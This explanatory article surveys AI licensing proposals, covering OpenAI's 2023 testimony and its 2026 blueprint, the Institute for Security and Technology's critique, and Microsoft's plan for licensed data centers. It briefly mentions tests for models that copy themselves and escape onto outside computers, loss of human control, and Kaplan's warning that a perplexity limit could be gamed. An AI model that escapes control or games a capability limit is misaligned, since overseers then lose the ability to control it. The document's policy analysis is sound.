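# Industry proposals to license AI data centers and frontier models

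## What it means to license an AI model or a data center

An artificial intelligence (AI) license is permission a company must get from a public authority before it trains or releases an AI model, or runs a data center used for either. Since May 2023, some of the companies these rules would cover, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, have asked governments to license, certify or test the most powerful systems. Their plans mostly concern frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The plans differ a good deal in what a regulator could stop, and this is not always clear from the words "license" and "certificate".

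### Spring 2023 and the return of the question

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months many millions of people were using it. In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, a much stronger model. On May 4 the White House summoned the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favor of licensing. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Graham wanted the agency to be able to issue and revoke licenses. Several senators thought Congress had overprotected social media companies with Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability, and did not want to repeat that mistake.

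The federal government then lost interest in such controls, and by 2025 it was opposing state attempts to regulate frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates renewed federal interest to April 2026. That month Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release, but its June order made participation voluntary. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI firms,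 let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws.

### Licenses and weaker tools

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University, defines licensing as authorization to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. For example, a manufacturer that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies and a draft label. The agency reviews them, and sometimes inspects the factory, before it allows sales. Its authority over the company continues after approval. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs US agencies, "licensing" includes suspending, revoking and attaching conditions to a license as well as granting or denying it.

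Other tools require less of the company than a license does, or require it later. "Refusal" can mean that the company will not comply or that the authority will not consent. For most of the tools below, only the company can refuse.

| Tool | Who must act | When | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | The company applies; the authority decides | Before the activity starts | The activity is illegal without approval, and the authority can withdraw approval later |
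| Registration | The company files its details | Usually before it operates | The company faces penalties for not filing; a complete filing needs no approval |
| Certification | The company asks an outside body to confirm that it meets a standard | Before or after release | The company goes without the certificate and loses any customers or legal benefits that depend on it |
| Required testing without a veto | The company submits its model to an evaluator | Before release or at set intervals | The company faces penalties for skipping the test; a bad result alone does not stop the release |
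| Reporting | The company sends information to the authority or publishes it | On a schedule or after an incident | The company faces fines; the model stays in use |
| Liability after harm | The injured party sues; a court decides | After the harm | The company risks damages but needs nobody's consent beforehand |

Registration is less demanding than licensing, though operating without it may also be illegal. Agents of foreign governments who fail to register with the US Justice Department, for example, risk up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Guha and colleagues compare registering to ticking a box, and say it lets a government see who is active in a field and respond when something goes wrong. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues that governments should start with registration alone. On this view, licensing works in mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and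 know which precautions help. AI developers and regulators have no settled methods for safety testing or laboratory security, so licensing would slow releases while enforcing standards whose effects nobody understands well.

Weak enforcement can also make a reporting requirement ineffective. Sponsors of US clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, and late reporting can bring fines of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55 percent of trials broke this rule, and federal officials had avoided penalizing anyone. Reporting requirements for AI would also need enforcement. A June 2026 House bill, covered in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Receiving such a report would not by itself give an agency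 the authority to act on it.

Required testing gives an authority better information than a company's own account does. State legislators disagree about whether to require it. CSIS found that lawmakers in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their frontier AI bills before the final text, while Illinois lawmakers kept it in theirs, S.B. 315. The value of testing, like that of certification, depends heavily on who does it and who pays for it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage securities received top ratings. Lorica would rather follow the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization with independent standards and long experience in finding out how products fail.

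Liability leaves a company free to act but makes it pay for any damage it causes. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an article by a RAND Corporation policy analyst, explains that some people find this insufficient because, if the harm could be severe enough, a rule that takes effect only afterward comes too late. Lorica raises practical difficulties as well, asking how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the business that built a product on it, and how insurers could price a risk with so little history.

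A government can also have the power to stop a model without requiring a license. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Unlike licensing, which requires a company to satisfy the authority before it starts, this power depends on officials noticing the danger and acting in time.

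The names of these tools don't reliably show how they work. Companies "register" pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs and benefits and may refuse, so the registration is effectively a license. The *Administrative Procedure Act* includes certificates and registrations in its definition of a license. The key questions about any proposal are whether the company must wait for consent and whether the authority may withhold it.

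### Training, release and the data center

Smith identifies three things a license could cover, which are the computing site, the training of a frontier model, and the model's release to users. He uses OpenAI and Microsoft as his example, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's hardware. Microsoft, as the data center operator (the company that runs the buildings and chips, for itself or for customers), would hold a license approving its high-performance sites for training. OpenAI would apply for a second license to train a frontier model at one of those sites, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. A legislature could also combine the three into one license, or require only a release license and make it depend on how safely the company had trained the model.

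The effect of refusing a license depends on what the license covers. If an authority refuses to license a data center, nobody may train a frontier model there, however careful the developer. If it refuses a training license, the model is never trained. If it refuses a release license, the finished model stays inside the company, where employees can still use it and thieves can still try to steal it.

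That last case is the main argument for licensing early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes a license to release a model as the more familiar form, close to what other high-risk industries already have, but says it would probably not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because someone could steal or leak one before release. Guha and colleagues note that a release license would also not cover a model its developer never intends to release widely. Smith adds that a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured computing cluster.

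Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own hardware. A company can release a closed model's parameters at any time, but, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, it cannot take them back. If an authority revoked a release license a month after downloads began, it could punish the developer but not recover the model, so only a decision made before release can keep the model from spreading.

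A license granted before training can only set conditions on the developer, such as its security against theft, its assessment of the risks, and its procedures for recording incidents, because there is no model to test yet. A regulator that waits until release can test the model but still has to decide what counts as passing. Guha and colleagues compare the problem with car crash tests, which imitate real accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate, and its developer may keep changing it after approval, so the regulator must also decide when an update is large enough to need a new license. Carpenter (2024) discusses "approval regulation", in which a government license depends on a required minimum of experiments, and lists the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons an FDA-style scheme may fit frontier AI badly.

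Smith concedes that the science of testing is in its infancy but reaches the opposite conclusion to *AI Model Registries*, arguing that developers should have to test their models rigorously as a condition of the license, even though better methods would first take significant research and investment. Both positions date from 2024. Mythos has since weakened any claim that the dangers are too speculative to regulate, but the fact that a model can find vulnerabilities does not establish how much of that ability is too much. *Frontier AI Regulation* took a middle position in 2023. It reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and considered it excessive for the models of that year.

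Licensing also raises concerns about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, held workshops on frontier AI rules and named capture by powerful incumbents as a risk in designing such rules. Microsoft and OpenAI staff were technical contributors to the workshops.

### Why the data center attracts regulators

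Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing hardware is suited to regulation because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny it to a particular user, its capacity is measurable, and a few firms dominate key steps in its production. There are few large sites. The research organization Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to find them, and covered 96 in November 2026. Two months earlier, when it covered 86, it estimated that those sites held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The sites run on specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Their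 power use also makes them detectable. Including cooling, the 96 sites have a capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with a peak demand of 11 gigawatts in New York City. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough on their own.

A regulator can use satellite images to confirm that a building exists and estimate how much power it needs, but must rely on the operator to learn which model is being trained there and for whom. Sastry and colleagues warn that closer monitoring could expose personal data and commercial secrets.

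Lawmakers also decide which models a rule should cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Training computation is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used 10²⁶ FLOP and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

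These thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins and know whether the rule will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that their weakness is using computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers build strong models with less computation, so a fixed threshold may miss more of them each year. Companies can also design products to fall below a limit, as Nvidia did by making slower chips when the United States restricted exports of powerful ones to China. The EU Act partly addresses these problems by letting regulators designate a model based on its capabilities even if its training stayed under the threshold. A data center license has no such remedy for a small, specialized model that is dangerous in one field, because its developer may never need a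 large data center.

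## OpenAI's proposals from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most powerful AI models. He later told a Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous". In June 2026 OpenAI asked for a federal body that would test such models but could not stop their release.

### The license Altman asked for

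Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, devoted most of his written statement of May 16 to OpenAI's products and safety work and discussed regulation near the end. He wrote that companies building the most powerful models should have to meet safety requirements, including internal and external tests before release, and should publish the results. To make sure they do, he wrote, the government "should consider" licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted a broad range of experts to write the standards and keep them current, and governments to consider how licensing could work worldwide.

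Because the written text allows either licensing or registration, Congress could have followed it by passing a registration law that gave no official a say over any release.

Altman's spoken testimony was more specific. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, and *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the replies. Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it. His third proposal was to require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Under this plan, the authorities could stop a model by refusing the developer a license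 or by failing the finished model.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the agency might be American or global. Altman told Senator Richard Durbin that the United States could lead in setting international standards because of its power over the companies that supply AI chips. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." He agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, an idea close to what Microsoft endorsed later that month. The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a review like the FDA's, in which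 the developer has to make a case that the benefits outweigh the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she conceded under pressure from Graham that some tools might need a license.

Altman later narrowed the proposal. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover something so vast, he answered that he did not mean it for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted licensing to apply as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields, and he did not know how long that would take. By that standard, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not have needed a license.

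Senator Jon Ossoff then asked where the law should set its threshold. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, although it would be harder to write. His two impromptu examples were a model that can manipulate what people believe or do and a model that can help create new biological agents. A capability threshold fits a release license better than a development license, because a model can't be tested before it is trained.

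In his answers, Altman described computing power as a way to identify the models that a license should cover and as a source of American leverage abroad. He did not ask for data centers to be licensed.

### What the superintelligence post exempted

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

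In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed that any AI effort above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power, should eventually be subject to an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of its likely requirements, and individual countries could follow. The founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make this workable. Such tracking was the closest OpenAI came in 2023 to proposing oversight of data centers, and it would have monitored the sites without licensing them.

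They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with the new authority backing the agreement. Brockman and Altman returned to a similar idea in November 2026.

The founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and worried that applying the same standards to weaker models would draw attention away from the dangerous ones. Quartz found it unclear which models would be exempt, though the exemption seems to have covered every model on the market at the time. The post named no test for whether a model had reached the threshold, so the proposal could remain inactive for as long as people disagreed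 about whether any model had.

### How the July 2023 paper treated licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, developed the idea in much more detail. Four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, including Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, who were among the first six names. Others worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. The paper included a note that its authors did not necessarily endorse every claim and that their employers were not committed to any of them. It therefore shows what OpenAI's policy staff were thinking about, but not what the company had promised to accept.

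"Frontier AI Regulation" listed three ways to enforce safety standards, from least to most strict: voluntary certification; a supervisory authority that could name offenders, fine them and, in serious cases, shut them out of the market; and a license. The paper said self-regulation alone would probably fall short for frontier models, and that governments could begin at once with standards and better information about what developers were doing.

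They wanted to license development as well as release, both because of the risk of theft and because the boundary between the two stages is blurred in practice, since paid testers and a company's own staff use a model well before the public does. As precedents for controlling research in dangerous fields, they cited American rules on experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and on certain dangerous germs and toxins, most holders of which must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

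The paper also offered an answer to a problem that Altman's pass-or-fail tests left open, namely what to do with an unclear result. It described four outcomes:

- If assessors find no severe risk, even allowing for later improvements to the model, frontier regulation adds no restrictions.
- If they find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer limits who can obtain the model's parameters and watches for new evidence, perhaps for 12 months.
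- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer releases the model with safeguards such as identity checks on customers or a ban on certain applications.
- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not deploy the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

A regulator running this scheme would need good tests and people able to interpret them. The authors conceded that both were lacking, with evaluation methods still at an early stage. An agency short of expertise would depend on the companies for information, which the authors thought could lead to regulatory capture. They warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

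### "Disastrous": the 2025 hearing

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", chaired by Senator Ted Cruz. By then OpenAI had opposed California's S.B. 1047, and the Trump administration was removing what it regarded as barriers to AI. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

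Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), concerned chips, energy and the $500 billion Stargate data center project. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he wrote. He did not mention licensing or approval before release, but he wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI while President Trump was in office. In 2023 he had told Hirono that the approach to AGI was the reason to have a licensing scheme, so by his own forecast the time for one was near.

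In the best-known exchange, Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to the race for AI if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", according to the transcript on the note-taking site Coconote. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," and then moved on to the computing power, algorithms and data that AI developers need.

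Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized Altman's answer as calling proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". That summary is broader than Cruz's question. OpenAI already vetted its own systems, and Cruz had asked about government approval for AI in general, of a kind he described as heavy-handed. Few witnesses would have defended it in those terms. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported that Cruz claimed after the hearing that all four witnesses had agreed with him.

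Still, a license is a form of prior approval, and Altman had once asked for licensing. He could have told Cruz that he opposed approval for ordinary AI products and still supported it for the few most powerful models, but he did not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a changed political mood.

Altman agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, said that "of course there need to be some guardrails", and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But he was less supportive than the other witnesses of even a modest federal role. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, needed to set AI standards, the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need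 it. It can be helpful." Two years earlier, his written testimony had praised the institute's work on managing AI risk.

### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI moved back toward supporting regulation in 2026. That spring it published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which drew a mixed response. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that it improved on vaguer earlier documents and had good ideas about audits and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI executives that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

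OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, set out the company's plan for federal law. The company's announcement a day later, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), welcomed the White House's voluntary June order as a step for Congress to build on. The blueprint concerns the most severe risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

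The proposal gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and what risk remains, and could recommend changes.

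OpenAI defines CAISI's role as to evaluate and recommend, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. The law would also set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

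OpenAI defends this design as a way to keep "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models in frequent steps and learning from their use. It also warns against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper" when outside researchers and testing firms could contribute. The blueprint opens with the principle that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Under this plan, governments would write the rules, but the company would decide on each release.

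Developers would have several other duties whether or not they planned a release. They would assess their models for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and shield whistleblowers from retaliation. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed the requirements, including their own published frameworks. Organizations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds. These would cover internal deployments and progress toward recursive self-improvement, which an evaluation tied to public release could miss.

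The blueprint addresses liability only briefly. It proposes that companies face enforceable consequences for breaking the transparency, reporting and safety rules, and that the law hold them accountable for severe harms without "blanket safe harbors". Altman was similarly general in 2023, when he told senators that companies bore clear responsibility for their tools but that he did not yet know the right legal framework.

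In return for these duties, the company wants the federal framework to preempt state law, so that states could no longer regulate the same frontier safety risks. States would keep their authority over matters such as child protection, electricity and the environment. OpenAI praises three state measures, California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315, and proposes that Congress adopt their common elements nationally, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

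The blueprint proposes almost no regulation of data centers. It treats computing power as a national advantage to protect through stronger export controls and investment in chips, energy and infrastructure. It contains no compute threshold, and it uses capability thresholds without specifying their levels. Data center operators would not need a license, and they would not have to identify their customers or report large training runs. The blueprint also omits the 2023 suggestion that authorities track computing power and energy use.

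### One model under both schemes

In 2023, Altman suggested several abilities as licensing thresholds, including the ability to give real help to someone designing a new pathogen. A developer might discover that a model has this ability only after training it.

Under the 2023 scheme, the developer needs a license before it begins, assuming officials have set the threshold low enough to include its project. After training, the required tests reveal the problem, so the developer may not deploy the model. It can strengthen the safeguards and try again, with outside auditors checking the new results. If it releases the model anyway, the agency can revoke its license, which would bar it from working on models at that level.

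Under the 2026 scheme, the developer needs no approval to train the model. It secures the model, assesses it for biological risk and submits it to CAISI, whose staff find the same problem and recommend delaying release until the safeguards improve. The developer can agree, or it can publish the finding, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and release the model on the planned date. Customers, reporters and investors may punish it for doing so, and it may owe damages if a catastrophe follows. States could not impose a stricter rule, because federal law would preempt it.

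If CAISI has several models waiting and runs out of time, the developer may release its model before the government has finished examining it. Federal agencies might still be unable to use that model, even though everyone else could, because OpenAI also wants them to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. Altman set no deadline in 2023, and under an ordinary license a company has no right to proceed while its application is unanswered.

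The schemes also differ if the developer never offers the model to the public and uses it to speed up its own research. A development license would cover the model, but the 2026 evaluation would not take place because only a public release triggers it. A certified assessor might find the model during a periodic review and report it to CAISI, which could inform policymakers but not order the company to stop using it.

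The 2026 plan works better than the 2023 plan when the evaluators are wrong. If a flawed test marks a harmless model as dangerous, the developer has to explain a public disagreement under the 2026 plan, whereas the 2023 plan would delay the release and keep the model from people it could have helped. The importance of this advantage depends on how often the tests would be wrong and how much harm the worst release could do. False alarms are the greater worry for a model that answers customer complaints, but if a model helps make pathogens, a single mistaken release could do far more harm than many delays.

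The comparison is limited because Altman's plan was a few sentences of testimony, while the blueprint is a nine-page document. He did not specify how long a review could take, who would pay for it, or how a company could appeal. A statute based on his plan might have included deadlines too.

### The criticism from the Institute for Security and Technology

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published the most detailed criticism of the blueprint on June 18, 2026. In a markup that kept the original's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) went through OpenAI's text provision by provision and asked what it would take to make each one work.

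Khan argues that the required evaluation is closer to advice than to a condition of release. In practice, CAISI would be a well-funded government testing team whose findings the developer has to disclose. She considers this workable for most risks but the weakest point in the design for the worst ones, because damages paid after a catastrophe do not undo it. She grants that there is real value in not letting a single government censor decide whether a company can release a model, but says that OpenAI's way of preventing this removes the only means of blocking a release.

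Khan thinks the deadline makes this worse because it loosens the rule when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. She expects a shortage of people more than of computing power, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one, and experts can earn more in industry. She suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it must test or granting a time-limited extension when it misses the deadline. The extension would be an easy amendment, and it would give developers a date to plan around without letting them proceed just because an overworked agency had not responded.

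Much of the plan depends on measurements and institutions that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations and whistleblowers rely on the term. "Critical safety incident" could also prove hard to define. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later it was still not settled which incidents companies had to report.

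Her main worry is therefore timing. Congress can displace state laws in one vote, but it will take years to develop working evaluation methods and a supply of qualified assessors. S.B. 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. If Congress preempted state laws before the federal system was ready, companies could have a period with no state rules and no working federal ones.

OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses the risk that state rules will lapse before federal rules take effect. It calls for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", and asks that CAISI receive new duties only as it gains the resources to carry them out. Congress could still enact the framework before anyone can operate it. The blueprint postpones the required evaluations until CAISI is ready but does not clearly postpone preemption. Congress could resolve this by providing that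 each state rule lapses only when the federal rule replacing it takes effect.

Khan also questions the use of auditors hired and paid by the companies themselves. These auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, categories Khan finds broad enough to hide almost anything. She would have them file unredacted copies of their reports with a regulator. She also doubts the need for a new industry of certified assessors. The federal government uses accredited private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly and might start sooner.

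Khan regards her point about benchmarks as the most lasting. OpenAI would have CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, using data they supply. Whoever defines such a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, and Khan warns that a neutral law that relies on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. Some cooperation is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies. She proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content.

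She has fewer doubts about other parts. Congress could base transparency rules on reports that the large developers already publish, and whistleblower protection on existing statutes, though both would need clearer definitions. The government could restrict its own purchases without new legal authority. These measures are useful, but none would let an official keep a dangerous model from the public.

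### Agreed limits and the perplexity measure

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a point beyond which developers would not go without first showing that they had adequate safeguards. The June blueprint had not included such a threshold. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The leading developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

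The idea recalls the yearly limit on progress in the 2023 superintelligence post. Unlike a license, which a public authority issues and can withdraw, the limits would come from an agreement among companies. Such an agreement could also conflict with competition law. Khan had already warned in June that the legal protection OpenAI requested for developers who share safety information could let rivals coordinate on release norms and capability thresholds, and a joint limit on capabilities would be coordination of that kind.

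Any limit on capability needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N that it gave to the N pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

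A model that gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another would have a perplexity of 4 on those two words, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, and no one has to decide which tasks count as dangerous. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models divide it into pieces.

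Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

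## Microsoft's 2023 plan for licensed data centers

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) asked governments to license data centers, a request OpenAI has not made. The policy paper is dated May 25, nine days after Altman's first Senate testimony, and has a foreword by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president. Microsoft was proposing a license for its own business, since it had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4.

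Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for a license for the most powerful models and for a new agency to issue it. It also proposed a second license for data center operators, and "safety brakes" that would let people disengage AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Microsoft called these early ideas that needed further work, and it developed some much further than others.

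### Rules for three layers

Microsoft argued that the law should follow the layers in which companies build AI. Its diagram shows five: data centers at the bottom, then the software that speeds up training, the trained models, the programming interfaces that connect models to other software, and applications such as ChatGPT. Different companies may control different layers, and Microsoft wanted each to be responsible for the part it controls. It proposed duties at three of the five layers.

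| Layer | Example from 2023 | Who has the duty | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, or a bank's lending software | The organization that offers or uses the application | Compliance with existing and future laws on whatever the application does |
| Models | GPT-4 | The developer | Safety and security requirements before release, a license to deploy the model for permitted uses, and monitoring afterward |
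| Infrastructure | Microsoft's supercomputer in Iowa | The data center operator | A license based on security, export-control compliance and the means to keep people in control of AI that runs critical infrastructure |

For AI applications, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. Its example was a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. Racial discrimination in lending is illegal, and the bank could not defend itself by blaming a machine. A model's effects often depend on how a business uses it, so in many cases nobody can test for them until the business has built its product. Existing agencies would enforce the laws but would need new specialists. The FDA, for instance, would need people who can judge how a drug company used AI in a clinical trial.

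A company that built an ordinary product on someone else's licensed model would therefore not need a license of its own.

### The model license

Microsoft wanted licensing to apply to only a small number of frontier models, which it called "highly capable AI models". It proposed identifying them at first with a compute threshold and replacing that "in short order" with a capability threshold. The capability threshold would cover abilities that matter for safety and security, and breakthroughs that people need to understand before going further. Microsoft did not give a number for the compute threshold or list the abilities that the capability threshold would cover.

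Altman had not intended licensing to apply to the models of 2023. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of the kind of model it was worried about, but did not say that GPT-4 should need a license.

Microsoft gave more detail than Altman about what a developer would have to do. The developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and would assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or breakthrough abilities. Its own experts and outsiders would test the model extensively before release, and the project would pass several checkpoints along the way. The terms of release would depend on how risky the model was and how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. Monitoring after release would check that the safeguards worked and that people could still control the model.

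These graded terms give a regulator more options than the pass-or-fail result in Altman's testimony. The regulator could, for example, permit a model for some uses and forbid it for others.

The regulator's power over training is less clear. Microsoft referred to a license "to develop or deploy" a model, but in its chart the model license covers deployment, and the only step it described before training is a notice, which does not require the developer to wait for an answer. If the law required only this notice, the plan would leave the same gap before release as an ordinary release license. The checkpoints would help if the regulator could stop a project at one of them, but Microsoft did not specify who would run them or what would happen to a project that failed.

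Brad Smith presented the plan in a Washington speech, which Microsoft's podcast carried. He said in *Governing AI* that the agency would be "informed of the testing" before a developer deployed such a model. He also said that the model would have to meet safety requirements and that AI would need a license, as airplanes and cars do, so he evidently expected the agency to be able to refuse approval, not just receive reports. He wanted licensing to move quickly enough not to slow innovation, but he did not propose a deadline, or the right OpenAI requested in 2026 to release a model whenever the government missed one.

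Microsoft also wanted the license to set up a regular exchange of information between developers and the regulator, so that both could act quickly on anything that affected safety. It wanted the license to provide a basis for cooperation between countries too, because a model's parameters are easy to send across borders.

### The data center license

Microsoft thought a regulator would need help from data center operators to enforce the license for AI models. It called the large, specialized data centers "an effective control point" and compared its proposal to the rules for telecommunications networks.

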